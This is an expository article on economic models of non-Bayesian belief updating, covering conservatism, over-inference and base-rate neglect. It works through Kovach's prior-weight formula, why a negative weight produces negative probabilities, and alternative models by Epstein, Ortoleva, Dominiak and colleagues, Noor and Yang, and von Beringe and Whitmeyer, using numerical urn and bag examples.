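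The result for the colour of the bag looks like ordinary conservatism, with a belief of 71.25% instead of 80%. In Grether's formula, this belief corresponds to a signal weight c of 0.45 and a prior weight d of 1. In Edwards's two-urn problem, where the correct answer is 97% and most people say 70% or 80%, δ would be between about 0.36 and 0.57.

The models differ more when signals are strong. With a prior of 50% and a constant δ of 0.5, no single signal can raise belief above 75%, because the prior always has half the weight. With a c of 0.5 in Grether's formula, a strong enough signal can bring belief arbitrarily close to certainty.

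More strangely, the rows for the "blue" result show that in this model, a person who has heard that the test gave "red" still gives a probability of 18.75% to states in which it gave "blue". This violates consequentialism, since they would still pay for a bet that wins only if the result was "blue". It makes sense for someone who isn't sure whether to believe what they have heard, like the woman in the energy example, but is harder to accept for Phillips and Edwards's participants, who had no obvious reason to doubt the colour of a chip. Most urn experiments offer no bets on the signal itself, so they can't test this part of the model.

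### Measuring the degree of conservatism

Bets on events that the information has ruled out nevertheless measure δ directly. The Bayesian posterior of such an event is zero, so any probability the person still gives it comes from the prior. In the table, the probability of a blue bag with a "blue" result falls from 0.25 to 0.125, so δ = 0.125/0.25 = 0.5.

The same reasoning gives Kovach a test for whether δ is constant. Suppose event C is incompatible with both A and B. If δ is the same for all events, the person is just as willing to bet on C after learning A as after learning B. Kovach calls this condition Weak Consequentialism and proves that it holds exactly when δ is constant. A researcher can then rank people's conservatism by how much they would pay for a bet on A after learning A. A Bayesian would pay the full value of the prize, and more conservative people would pay less.

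*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) obtains a constant weight on the prior in a more general model, where a person who learns A only has to become more confident of A, not certain of it. The paper suggests that the person may consider the information less reliable than the researcher does, or may not remember it perfectly.

Some evidence links lost confidence to inconsistent choices. Kovach cites a 2012 experiment by Dominiak and others with bets in which some probabilities were unknown. Some participants violated dynamic consistency, consequentialism or both. All participants reported less confidence in their choices after receiving information, and those who violated both conditions reported the largest drop.

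Noor and Yang explain conservatism as distrust of the signal by someone who still follows Bayes' rule. In their model, a person gives some probability to the signal working as described and the rest to an alternative account of where signals come from. They prove that the person's beliefs are conservative when the alternative is that signals carry no information. For example, someone might give a 50% probability to the bag test working as described and a 50% probability to its giving either colour at random. Their probability of a red bag is then 72% after "red" and 50% after "blue", compared with 80% and 33% for someone who trusts the test. These beliefs are also averages of the prior and the trusting person's posterior, with a weight δ on the prior of 0.44 after "red" and 0.57 after "blue". δ is higher after "blue" because the described test gives "blue" less often than the random one would,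 so a "blue" result is a reason to suspect that the test doesn't work.

After "red", this doubter's beliefs are close to those of Kovach's conservative with a δ of 0.5, but the two make different plans. The conservative paid $1 for the plan to take the bet after "red", and later regretted it. The doubter already doubts the test when planning and values the plan at only $73, so they keep the $75.

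The two kinds of people may also respond differently when a signal becomes rarer. If its probability falls by the same proportion under every hypothesis, its likelihood ratio doesn't change, so a Bayesian who trusts the source updates just as much, but a doubter has more reason for suspicion. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which participants updated less, on average, when the signal was rarer, with the prior and the likelihood ratio fixed.

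Kovach extends his model to people who are unsure how much to trust a signal and so hold a range of beliefs. Someone who starts with a prior of exactly 62.5%, and who considers any δ between 0.25 and 0.75 reasonable after "red", ends up with beliefs ranging from 67% to 76%. The signal has made this person's beliefs less precise, which can't happen to a Bayesian with a single prior.

### Conservatism that varies with the signal

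Kovach's theorem allows δ to differ between events, and he uses this to connect conservatism with other biases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and discount evidence against it. The person in the example initially thinks the bag is probably red. If their δ is 0.2 after "red" and 0.8 after "blue", their belief in a red bag rises to 76.5% after "red" but falls only to 57% after "blue", when it should fall to 33%. Their belief therefore rises to 69% on average, although a Bayesian's average belief would stay at 62.5%. Similarly, someone who reacts more to good news than to bad has a lower δ after good news.

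Representativeness works in the same way. Kovach supposes that people have a smaller δ after signals that resemble the state they point to. If a "red" result strongly suggests a red bag to someone and a "blue" result suggests a blue bag less strongly, their δ might be 0 after "red" and 0.5 after "blue". Their probability of a red bag would then rise to 80% after "red" but fall only to 48% after "blue". They react more strongly to the more representative signal, as Kahneman and Tversky would expect, but only because they are less conservative about it. They never react more strongly than a Bayesian would.

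In Kahneman and Tversky's cab problem, Kovach's model allows any answer between the prior of 15% and the Bayesian 41%, but the median answer was 80%. Kahneman and Tversky's uninformative description of Dick is a clearer case. One group's prior and Bayesian posterior were both 30%, so every value of δ gives 30%, but the median answer was 50%. To represent a belief beyond the Bayesian posterior, δ would have to be negative, which Kovach notes is difficult to allow with a general state space.

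## Why over-inference is hard to represent on a general state space

Kovach's formula puts a conservative person's new belief between the prior and the Bayesian posterior, with δ as the degree of conservatism. Someone who overreacts ends up past the Bayesian posterior, which would correspond to a negative δ. A δ of −0.2, for example, would mean moving 20% further than Bayes' rule requires. In a remark after his theorem, Kovach concludes that over-inference, which he also calls "prior-neglect", is difficult to represent this way on a general state space, because a negative δ gives some states a negative probability.

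### Past the Bayesian posterior

In the four-state example, a person starts with a probability of 62.5% for a red bag, and a "red" result should raise it to 80%. With a δ of −0.2, the formula takes 1.2 times the Bayesian posterior and subtracts 0.2 times the prior:

| State | Prior | Bayesian posterior after "red" | Belief with δ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bag, "red" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Blue bag, "red" | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.215 |
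| Red bag, "blue" | 0.125 | 0 | −0.025 |
| Blue bag, "blue" | 0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Total for a red bag | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.835 |

The total of 83.5% looks like an ordinary case of overreaction, and it leads to ordinary choices. Suppose the person cares only about expected money and can choose between $82 for certain and a bet that pays $100 if the bag is red. Before the test they prefer the $82, because they value the bet at only $62.50. They also plan to take the $82 if the result is "red", because they expect the bet to be worth $80 then. When the test does give "red", they value the bet at $83.50 and take it.

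This violates Dynamic Conservatism, Kovach's condition that people keep a preference when their initial ranking and their plan agree. The violation alone is not a serious objection, because the condition is meant to exclude overreaction, and a theorist who wants to allow overreaction will need a different condition anyway.

The negative entries are a worse problem. Suppose that, after the "red" result, someone gives this person a free ticket that pays $100 if the bag is red and the test said "blue". The ticket can't lose money, but they value it at −$2.50, so they would pay up to $2.50 to get rid of it. Economists would call having no ticket a dominated act, because having the free ticket yields at least as much in every state and more in some. This person also gives the states in which the test said "red" a total probability of 107.5%, so they would pay $107 for a ticket that pays $100 if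 the test said "red", and lose $7 for certain.

In the cab problem, the prior is 15%, the correct answer is 41%, and the usual answer is 80%. Giving the usual answer requires a δ of about −1.46. If the states describe both the colour of the cab and what the witness said, a person with this δ assigns a probability of 204% to the witness having said what he did say.

The set of all probability distributions over the four states can be pictured as a solid shape. A prior that gives every state some probability lies inside it. The Bayesian posterior lies on the surface because it gives the excluded states zero probability. A conservative person's beliefs stop partway between the prior and the posterior. Beliefs that moved past the posterior in the same direction would fall outside the shape, because they would give the excluded states negative probabilities.

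### Three assumptions that rule out a negative δ

The same argument works for any state space and any prior. It needs three assumptions:

1. The event that the person learns excludes at least one state to which they gave a positive prior probability.
2. The new belief lies on the line through the prior and the Bayesian posterior, so that μ_A = δ(A) × prior + (1 − δ(A)) × Bayesian posterior for some number δ(A), which may be negative.
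3. After learning the event, the person maximises expected utility, with a probability for each state that is zero or more.

Suppose event A excludes a state s whose prior μ(s) is positive. The Bayesian posterior of s is zero, so the formula reduces to μ_A(s) = δ(A) × μ(s). Expected utility requires μ_A(s) to be zero or more, so δ(A) cannot be even slightly negative, which rules out over-inference. A model of over-inference must therefore give up the formula, the positive prior on excluded states, or expected utility, and each choice has a drawback.

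If we drop expected utility, we can keep the negative numbers, but then the person pays to get rid of free tickets. People do make mistakes with probabilities, but the experiments didn't find this one. A natural repair is to replace the negative numbers with zeros and rescale the rest to add up to 1. In the example, this turns 0.86 and 0.215 into 0.8 and 0.2, which is the Bayesian posterior. The overreaction disappears because the extra 3.5 points for a red bag came entirely from the negative numbers. This will always happen, because every belief on the line keeps the states inside the event in their original proportions.

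A person who hears "red" could instead give a probability of 83.5% to a red bag with a "red" result, 16.5% to a blue bag with a "red" result, and zero to everything else. These are proper probabilities, and they produce the same choices about the colour of the bag without any preference for dominated acts. But δ can no longer describe the belief, and expected utility alone doesn't limit where the belief may go. It would also let someone who hears "red" lower the probability of a red bag to 10%. Kovach derived his line from a condition on choices, so a model of overreaction needs a replacement for that condition.

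The obvious candidate is Dynamic Conservatism turned round. For an overreacting person, it is the Bayesian posterior that lies in the middle, between the prior and the new belief. So whenever the person prefers f to g both before and after learning A, the plan to swap g for f if A occurs should also look good to them:

if f ≽ g and f ≽_A g, then fAg ≽ g

This condition, the reverse of the one for conservatism, allows no overreaction if the person's tastes stay the same. By the reasoning behind Kovach's theorem, it makes the Bayesian posterior a weighted average of the prior and the new belief. In an excluded state, the Bayesian posterior is zero and the prior is positive. Since the new belief can't be negative, the average can be zero only if the prior has no weight. The new belief must therefore equal the Bayesian posterior.

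If an event rules out only states that a person already thought impossible, its prior probability is 1. Learning it doesn't change a Bayesian's beliefs, so there is nothing to overreact to. A model that allows overreaction in this case has to describe the information in another way.

One way is to leave the test out of the states. There are then two states, a red bag and a blue bag, which economists call payoff states because the bets depend only on them. A "red" result excludes neither. The formula gives the red bag a probability of

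δ × 5/8 + (1 − δ) × 4/5 = 0.8 − 0.175 × δ

This stays at or below 1 as long as δ is at least −8/7, or about −1.14. A "blue" result has the same limit, because the probability of a red bag falls to zero at −8/7. So a δ of −0.2, which was impossible with four states, is possible with two. The 80% answer to the cab problem is possible too, because the limit there is about −2.2.

The limit depends on the signal, however. If both colours are equally likely beforehand, these are the lowest possible values of δ:

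| Accuracy of the test | Bayesian posterior | Lowest possible δ |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | −9 |
| 75% | 75% | −1 |
| 95% | 95% | −0.11 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

A person with a constant δ of −0.2 would go from 50% to 104% after a "red" result from the 95% test. So even with payoff states, δ has to move towards zero as signals get stronger. In Grether's formula, a signal weight c above 1 never takes a probability beyond 100%. The limit on δ matters little for describing the experiments, because people mostly over-infer from weak signals, which allow a more negative δ. After a signal that is right 55% of the time, the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card experiment gives 56.5%, which corresponds to a δ of −0.3.

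Leaving the signal out of the states also loses information. Noor and Yang define acts on payoff states alone and specify the signal's stated accuracy separately. They point out that this demands less of an observer, who doesn't have to see how people choose among bets on signals. But those bets reveal how accurate a person thinks the signal is. Without them, an observer who sees a belief of 83.5% after a "red" signal can call it an overreaction only by comparison with the stated accuracy. The person may just think the signal is more accurate than stated.

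Another way is to replace events with a more general kind of information. In *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025) treat a piece of information as a set of probability distributions that are compatible with it. In their example, a patient's treatment may bring no improvement, partial improvement or complete improvement. A report that 80% of similar patients improved at least partially doesn't rule out any of the three outcomes. If the prior probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, their extension of Bayes' rule gives 20%, 48% and 32%, keeping partial and complete improvement in the same proportion. A δ of −0.2 would change these to 14%, 51.6% and 34.4%, which are all positive.

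The arithmetic allows this overreaction, but the model's Compliance condition rules it out by requiring the person to accept the report, so the chance of improvement has to be 80%, not 86%. In a version for people who don't fully trust their source, the new belief is an average of the prior and the belief they would hold if they accepted the report, so again they can only revise their belief too little. The paper also considers treating the report as a message and giving the person prior beliefs about which messages they might receive in each state. Essentially any way of revising beliefs is then consistent with Bayes' rule, so overreaction would be easy to represent but would no longer be an error.

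### States without hypotheses or signals

The difficulty goes beyond Kovach's formula because the definitions of over-inference and base-rate neglect both require hypotheses and signals. The four-state example has them only because its states have labels like "red bag" and "red result". In general, a state space is just a list of possibilities, and an event is any group of them.

Suppose someone rolls a fair die and tells you that the number is even. By Bayes' rule, 2, 4 and 6 now have a probability of one third each. It isn't clear what it would mean to over-infer from this news. Rolls of 2 and 4 both guarantee an even number, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and raising it to the power of the signal weight c leaves it at 1. A roll of 3 is ruled out for any positive c. The signal weight therefore has no effect on any comparison between two states.

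The prior weight d does affect beliefs about states, but it discounts the test along with the base rate, so the result isn't base-rate neglect. After a "red" result in the four-state example, the odds of the two remaining states are 4 to 1, the same as before the test. These odds are the prior odds of a red bag, 5 to 3, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, 2.4. Someone with a d of 0.5 who neglects only the base rate takes the square root of 5/3 and multiplies it by 2.4, which gives a 76% probability of a red bag. Applying the same d to the states means taking the square root of 4, which gives 67%. Discounting the base rate without the test requires first specifying which states belong to which hypothesis.

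The grouping of states also matters, because one event can support different hypotheses. A "red" result raises the probability of a red bag from 62.5% to 80%. It also raises the probability of a false alarm, meaning a "red" result from a blue bag, from 12.5% to 20%. Someone who is thinking about the colour of the bag and overreacts puts the probability of a red bag above 80%, and therefore that of a false alarm below 20%. Someone who is worried about false alarms and overreacts to the same result puts the probability of a false alarm above 20%, and therefore that of a red bag below 80%. They start from the same prior and learn the same event but err in opposite directions, so the event alone does not determine which of them is overreacting.

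One person also cannot overreact on both questions at once. Given a "red" result, either the bag is red or the result is a false alarm, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The belief with a δ of −0.2 raised them to 86% and 21.5%, and the negative probabilities of the excluded states canceled the extra 7.5 percentage points.

Conservatism avoids all of these problems. The conservative person with a δ of 0.5 puts the probability of the red bag with a "red" result at 65% and that of a false alarm at 16.25%. Both have risen, but too little, because the remaining 18.75% stays on states in which the test result was "blue", which the person should have ruled out. No one has to choose a question first. The formula can't produce an impossible belief either, because averaging two sets of probabilities always gives numbers that aren't negative and add up to 1. Bayesian updating already moves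 all the probability out of the excluded states, so someone who overreacts can give extra probability to one state inside the event only by taking it from another state inside it.

Base-rate neglect doesn't always produce a negative δ, even when the hypotheses are clear. In the payoff-state version of the example, the person with a d of 0.5 answers 76% after "red", between the prior of 62.5% and the correct 80%. Their δ is 0.25, so they look conservative. After "blue", they answer 28% when the correct answer is 33%, so their δ is −0.19. The same error makes δ positive for one signal and negative for the other. Kovach's phrase "prior-neglect" therefore describes a negative δ only when the signal goes against the prior.

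Neglect can even take δ above 1 when a supporting signal is weak enough, because people then become less confident of the hypothesis, as Benjamin and colleagues showed. In the store where 80% of the bags are red, a person who completely neglects the base rate gives a 75% probability that the bag is red after a "red" result, instead of 92%. Their probability falls below the prior when it should rise, which takes a δ of about 1.4, not a negative one. If the states include the test's results, that δ would also lower their probability that the result is "red" from 65% before they heard it to 51% afterwards.

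### An open question in 2021

Kovach writes that the behavioural foundations of over-inference "remain an open question". He had a condition on choices that holds exactly when a person is conservative, but there was no equivalent for people who over-infer.

Kovach has since been working on a new version with C. Chan. His CV from about 2023 lists it as under review, and his 2025 CV lists it as in preparation for submission. The 2021 text is still the latest public version.

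## Models of choice that allow too much weight on a signal

Economists had modelled overreaction before Kovach raised his question in 2021, and have since found new ways to model it. Most of their models avoid negative probabilities, either by starting from a different kind of choice or by not restricting beliefs to Kovach's line through the prior and the Bayesian posterior. Some models produce over-inference, some produce base-rate neglect, and others produce a change of mind that is neither.

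### An urge to overreact

Kovach infers beliefs from the choices people make after learning something. Epstein (2005), in *An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating*, infers them from the menus people choose before learning it. A menu is a set of acts from which a person will later pick one, and the person chooses a menu for each signal that might arrive.

In Epstein's example, an investor expects news about shares and has already decided what to hold if it is good. For the case where it is bad, she can commit now to a diversified portfolio, commit now to a riskless bond, or leave the choice between them open. Suppose she ranks committing to the diversified portfolio first, leaving the choice open second, and committing to the bond last. Someone who expected to choose well would lose nothing by leaving the choice open, so the investor must expect bad news to make her panic and want the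 bond. She must also expect to resist, because otherwise the open choice would be worth no more to her than the bond.

Epstein keeps expected utility for commitments but gives up the assumption that a menu is worth as much as the best option in it. The axioms imply that the person has two beliefs after each signal. One is the Bayesian posterior, which she considers correct when she plans. The other expresses her urge. She chooses by a compromise between them:

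choice belief = (1 − w) × Bayesian posterior + w × urge belief

Here w measures the strength of the urge. In the store where 62.5% of the bags are red, a "red" result should raise the probability of a red bag to 80%. Suppose the person cares only about expected money, her urge belief after "red" is 87%, and w is 0.5. Her choice belief is then 83.5%. If her menu after "red" contains a certain $84 and a bet that pays $100 on a red bag, she takes the $84. But the bet is worth $87 under her urge belief, and resisting that extra $3 takes effort, so the menu is worth only $81 to her when she plans. If the certain amount were $82, she would give in and take the bet, which she valued at $80 when planning.

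The urge belief can take many forms, and Epstein uses one called prior-bias to represent both conservatism and overreaction:

urge belief = (1 − λ) × Bayesian posterior + λ × prior

A positive λ pulls the urge back towards the prior. A negative λ pushes it past the Bayesian posterior, and a λ of −0.4 gives the 87% in the example. Combining the two formulas gives Kovach's formula with δ = w × λ, which here is −0.2. That value produced negative probabilities on the four-state space but doesn't here. Epstein's formula covers only the colour of the bag, which is still uncertain after the signal, and not the probability of the result itself.

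Strong signals can still push the urge belief above 100%, as they did with Kovach's formula on payoff states. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, extend the model to any number of periods using the same formula. They show that a negative λ leads to over-inference after a run of heads from a coin of unknown bias. In a footnote, they concede that the urge belief is then a probability "only under special conditions".

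Other urges avoid the restriction. To model representativeness, Epstein supposes that the urge is to treat a signal as proof of the state it resembles. With a weight w of 0.2 on the urge, a "red" result that should give 80% gives 84%, and one that should give 95% gives 96%. The answer can't exceed 100% because it is an average of two probabilities. But the theorist has to specify which state each signal resembles.

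Epstein and colleagues also describe a positive sample-bias, in which the urge leans towards the frequencies observed so far. The person expects recent patterns to continue, as people do who believe in a "hot hand". With a negative sample-bias, she expects the next outcomes to make up for past ones, which is the gambler's fallacy. For someone learning about a fixed unknown, positive sample-bias takes this form:

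new belief = (1 − κ) × Bayesian posterior + κ × the posterior of someone who began with no opinion

In the store where 20% of the bags are red and the test is right 75% of the time, a "red" result should lead to a 43% belief that the bag is red. Someone who began with no opinion would say 75%. With a κ of 0.5, the new belief is 59%, halfway between the two and close to the 60% that Grether's formula gives for a prior weight d of 0.5. So positive sample-bias produces base-rate neglect but never a negative probability. Only the starting prior fades, unlike in the model by Benjamin and colleagues, where old signals fade too.

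Epstein and colleagues report, from a companion paper, that people who underreact in this framework eventually learn the truth with certainty, whereas people who overreact can become certain of something false. For example, suppose a bag is red, each test is right 60% of the time, and a person who is almost sure the bag is blue always changes her belief by twice as much as Bayes' rule requires. A "red" result should multiply her small probability of red by about 1.5, but she doubles it. A "blue" result should multiply it by about two thirds, but she multiplies it by one third. In ten tests with the expected six "red" results and four "blue" ones, a Bayesian's probability of red grows by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, while hers changes by a factor of 2⁶ / 3⁴, or 0.79. So once she is close enough to certain that the bag is blue, typical results from a red bag make her even more confident that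 it is blue.

Epstein also gives axioms for the prior-bias formula, so over-inference has had a foundation in choices among menus since the mid-2000s. Epstein doesn't claim to explain experiments with stated probabilities directly, because the model deals with subjective probabilities, for which a change of view isn't necessarily a mistake. The model also assumes that people foresee their own overreaction, but most of the students Esponda and colleagues studied didn't seem to doubt their first answers. People like that would see no reason to restrict their later choices, so their error wouldn't show up in their choice of menus.

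### A surprise that changes the prior

In 2012 the economist Pietro Ortoleva published a model in which a person follows Bayes' rule until something happens that she thought very unlikely. She then doubts her prior and looks for a better one. As Dominiak and colleagues describe the model, the person has a prior, a weight for every other prior she might adopt, and a threshold. If her prior gave the event a probability above the threshold, she applies Bayes' rule to it. Otherwise, she multiplies each prior's weight by the probability that prior gave the event, adopts the prior with the highest product, and applies Bayes' rule to that.

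Suppose a customer thinks 20% of the bags in a store are red, but allows that the figure might be 80%. She gives these two priors weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and her threshold is 20%. The test is right 75% of the time. One result in a hundred is smudged, whatever the colour of the bag.

| What she sees | Probability under her prior | Bayes' rule with her prior | Ortoleva's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "red" result | 35% | 43% | 43% |
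| Two "red" results | 16% | 69% | 97% |
| One smudged "red" result | 0.35% | 43% | 92% |

The smudge gives no information about the colour, so a smudged "red" result has a likelihood ratio of 3, just like a clean one. But a smudged result is rare enough to make the customer reconsider her prior, and she switches to the 80% prior. Neither weight in Grether's formula can make her respond differently to the two results, because a signal enters the formula only through its likelihood ratio. She reads the test correctly and uses her new prior in full. Her overreaction comes from replacing the old prior, which she does only when a signal is unexpected enough.

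The model works on any finite state space and always gives proper probabilities, since it applies Bayes' rule to an ordinary prior. It satisfies consequentialism and violates dynamic consistency only after surprises. Its weakness is that its prediction depends on how finely the person distinguishes events, as in the smudge example. This is because almost any event is improbable when described in enough detail.

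### Moving to the nearest belief

Dominiak and colleagues prove that Ortoleva's model describes the same behaviour as their own model, inertial updating, although the two look very different. In inertial updating, a person who learns an event adopts the belief closest to her prior among those that make the event certain, using her own measure of closeness.

Inertial updating keeps expected utility and consequentialism but replaces dynamic consistency with Ortoleva's axiom of Dynamic Coherence, which forbids certain circular patterns of belief. For example, if learning A makes a person certain of B, and learning B makes her certain of A, she must hold the same beliefs in both cases. Like Ortoleva's model, inertial updating works on a general state space and assigns zero probability to states that the observed event rules out.

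Different measures of distance lead to different errors. These are the probabilities of a red bag after a "red" result in the four-state example:

| How the person measures distance | Probability of a red bag |
|---|---|
| A measure that leads to Bayes' rule | 80% |
| Ordinary geometric distance | 69% |
| A measure that raises each state's prior to the power 0.5 | 67% |
| A measure that raises each state's prior to the power 1.25 | 85% |

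With geometric distance, the person splits the 37.5% probability of the excluded states equally between the two that remain, so she gives too little weight to the prior odds between them. The last row overshoots the Bayesian posterior without any negative numbers, and Dominiak and colleagues describe powers above 1 as overreaction to information.

It is doubtful that this is over-inference, as an urn from their paper helps to show. The urn holds 16 red balls, three blue and one yellow, and a person learns that the ball drawn isn't red. This doesn't favour blue over yellow, so a Bayesian still thinks blue is three times as likely, which gives blue a 75% probability. With a power of 1.25, the person raises that to 80%. The probability of blue has then moved too far from its prior of 15%, but the probability of yellow has moved too little, from 5% to 20% instead of 25%. The person has exaggerated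 the prior odds, which in Grether's formula means a d above 1.

This version has its own axioms, which require that learning an event not reverse the person's view of which of two remaining states is more likely, and that the odds she gives them not depend on which event she learned. These axioms allow powers above or below 1, and much else, so they don't single out people who overreact.

To reproduce Grether's formula with separate weights, Dominiak and colleagues need states that combine a hypothesis with a signal. The weight of a colour and a result together is then

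(prior of the colour)^(d − c) × (prior of the colour and result together)^c

After "red", a c of 1.5 with a d of 1 gives a red bag an 86% probability, which is ordinary over-inference. A c of 1 with a d of 0.5 gives 76%, which is ordinary base-rate neglect. Both cases put proper probabilities on all four states. But this formula is an example of a distance, and the paper gives no condition on choices that identifies people who use it. The formula also requires the theorist to know which states share a colour.

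In the 2023 version of the paper, someone designs a test to persuade another person. Dominiak and colleagues find that the way the person being persuaded distorts priors does not qualitatively change the best design, but the way she distorts signals can change it drastically.

### Distorting before or after updating

A person who distorts probabilities might distort the prior and the signal before applying Bayes' rule, or distort the result afterwards. Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2023), in *Coherent Distorted Beliefs*, take the true probabilities as known and study which distortion functions give the same beliefs in either order. In Grether's formula, the prior and the signal must be raised to the same power for the order to make no difference.

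In the four-state example, the prior odds of a red bag are 5 to 3 and the likelihood ratio of a "red" result is 2.4. If the person distorts first, her odds are (5/3)^d × 2.4^c. If she updates first, she gets the correct odds of 4 to 1, then raises them to the power d, as she would with any other belief about the colour. That gives 4^d, or (5/3)^d × 2.4^d. The two orders give the same odds only if c equals d.

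| Signal weight c | Prior weight d | Distort, then update | Update, then distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 76% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 86% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 85% | 85% |

Pure base-rate neglect and pure over-inference both fail. Someone can overshoot the Bayesian posterior only by overweighting the prior as well as the signal. The theorem requires at least three hypotheses, so the two-colour example only illustrates why the powers must match. The theorem also allows a fixed extra weight on particular states, as an optimist might give to pleasant ones.

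Chambers and colleagues prove that if the distorted probabilities of the signals must also add up to 1, even equal powers have to be 1, so the person reads every signal correctly. For example, the test gives "red" for 80% of red bags and "blue" for the other 20%. Raising these figures to the power 0.5 gives 0.89 and 0.45, which add up to 1.34 and so aren't probabilities.

They defend their condition partly by arguing that, if the order matters, a person would accept some bets when information comes after the distortion and reject the same bets when it comes before. The condition also means researchers don't need to know when people distort their beliefs. But it describes behaviour poorly. In Benjamin's averages, the prior has much more weight than the signal, except in the paid experiments with a single sample, where the two weights are close.

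### Trusting a test more than its stated accuracy

Noor and Yang also take the accuracy of the signal as given, but they study choices among acts whose outcomes depend on the payoff state, made before any signal and after each signal from a range of tests. They derive Bayes' rule with the stated accuracies from four main conditions and tabulate which of these conditions other updating rules break.

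Grether's rule violates the informational sure-thing principle. Suppose a person prefers f to g after a signal from one test, and also after the same signal from another test. Under the principle, she should still prefer f if she doesn't know which test produced the signal.

Over-inference breaks the principle in this example with three colours. Red, blue and green bags are equally common. One machine rings for 90% of red bags, 50% of green ones and 10% of blue ones. Another rings for 10% of red bags, 50% of green ones and 90% of blue ones. After a ring from either machine, the probability of a green bag is one third. Someone with a c of 1.5 puts it at about 29%, so she would rather have $31 than a bet that pays $100 if the bag is green. Now suppose a coin toss decides which machine to use, and she doesn't learn the result. The ring is then equally probable for every colour, so she stays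 at one third and prefers the bet. She therefore prefers the $31 if she knows which machine rang, whichever it was, but prefers the bet if she doesn't know.

Base-rate neglect violates a different condition, Consistency with Prior, which requires that making a signal less informative move a person back towards her prior. Someone with a c of 1 and a d below 1 violates this condition but satisfies the sure-thing principle, so Noor and Yang's table can't be right for every prior weight when it lists the sure-thing principle as the only failure of Grether's rule. With a d of 0.5 and a prior of 62.5%, a "red" result with a likelihood ratio of 2.4 raises her belief to 76%, but one with a ratio of 1.1 lowers it to 59%. She would choose a $100 bet on a red bag over a certain $60 before the test and after the strong result, but not after the weak one. The two errors therefore lead to different choices.

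According to the table, the prior-bias rule of Epstein and colleagues violates the condition that the odds between two states shouldn't depend on how probable the signal is in a third. All the rules in the table satisfy Homogeneity, the condition that a signal's rarity doesn't matter if its likelihood ratios stay the same. Noor and Yang drop only Homogeneity and get their distrustful Bayesian, who gives some probability to an alternative theory of the signal.

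Suspecting that signals are worthless makes a customer look conservative, as before, but she can also seem to overreact if she suspects that the test is better than stated. In the earlier store, 20% of the bags are red and the test is supposedly right 75% of the time. A customer who gives a 20% probability to the test being infallible in effect treats it as right 80% of the time. Her probability that the bag is red is then 50% after "red" instead of 43%, and 6% after "blue" instead of 8%. An observer who trusts the stated accuracy would call this over-inference, but it requires no negative probabilities and no departure from Bayes' rule.

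Since "red" results arrive at the stated rate, the customer's belief in a red bag rises on average, from 20% to about 21%. If 80% of the bags were red, it would fall by the same amount. Noor and Yang call this shift towards the middle "average base-rate neglect" and prove that it arises when the alternative theory is more accurate than the stated one for both hypotheses. The name is misleading, because the customer gives the base rate its full weight. If the stated theory is the more accurate one, people tend to move further towards what they already believed.

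This customer and someone with a high c respond differently to rare signals. Suppose the test usually gives no reading, and says "red" for 7.5% of red bags and 2.5% of blue ones. The likelihood ratio is still 3, so a person with a fixed c answers as before. But a "red" result is now much more likely if the test is infallible than if it works as described, so the customer raises her probability that the bag is red to 76%. Saeed's participants moved less, on average, after rarer signals, which fits a suspicion that signals are worthless better than a suspicion that they are more accurate than stated.

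Noor and Yang also find that believing signals might be worthless makes people underreact to rare signals from every test, but that no alternative theory makes them overreact to rare signals from every test. The second result assumes a certain range of tests and at least four states. To produce overreaction, the alternative has to exaggerate the stated differences between all the states in the same proportions, and one fixed theory can't do that for every test. With two states there is only one difference to exaggerate, so the customer who suspects that a test is infallible overreacts to any informative test.

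### How a bookmaker can exploit overreaction

von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, compare the two directions of error by what they can cost. They define overreaction as a belief that lies past the Bayesian posterior on the line from the prior, whatever caused it. A bookmaker knows how a person revises her beliefs but doesn't see which signal she received. He offers her bets after she has seen it.

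Suppose the person puts the probability that the bag is red at 83.5% after a "red" result, when it should be 80%. The bookmaker offers a bet that wins $18 if the bag is red and loses $82 if it is blue. The bet breaks even at 82%, and the evidence never justifies more than 80%, so nobody should accept it. She accepts it after "red" and loses $2 on average each time. If the bookmaker multiplies the stakes by a thousand, she loses $2,000 on average, so there is no limit to what he can take from her. Someone with a d of 0.5 is vulnerable too, because after a "blue" result she puts the probability at 28%, below the correct 33%.

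A person who always underreacts is safe from this bookmaker. Suppose she puts the probability of a red bag at 71% after "red" and 48% after "blue". If the bookmaker sells her a $100 bet on a red bag for $45, she buys it after either result. On average she loses about $12 after "blue" but gains $35 after "red", which is the more common result. The bookmaker can't offer the bet only after "blue" because he doesn't see the result. In Kovach's setting, the person who lost money on her conservatism traded with someone both before and after the news.

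Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that this safety may help explain why under-inference is so common in experiments, but their result doesn't test this conjecture. Mark Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) finds another advantage. With two hypotheses, the only departures from Bayes' rule under which people always prefer a more informative test are those that keep beliefs away from certainty. People who overreact can therefore be better off with a less informative test.

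### A condition for overreaction

Dynamic Conservatism reversed can serve as Kovach's missing condition if it covers only acts whose outcomes depend only on payoff states. Without that restriction, it fails on a general state space. Suppose f and g depend only on the colour of the bag. If a person prefers f to g both before the test and after "red", the condition requires that she also planned to prefer f if the result was "red". By the reasoning behind Kovach's theorem, the Bayesian posterior then lies between her prior and her new belief. The new belief can differ from the Bayesian posterior because a "red" result excludes neither colour.

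This is von Beringe and Whitmeyer's definition of overreaction, expressed in terms of choices. It doesn't identify the cause, because after a "blue" result it holds both for someone with a c of 1.5, who goes to 21%, and for someone with a d of 0.5, who goes to 28%. Separating the two causes would take choices at several priors or with several tests, as it does in experiments.

None of these models provides what Kovach was missing for an arbitrary list of states. Inertial updating with a distorted prior comes closest because it has axioms and needs no special structure, but it produces overreaction by exaggerating the prior odds. Epstein's axioms cover over-inference, but they concern menus and separate the signal from what remains uncertain afterwards.

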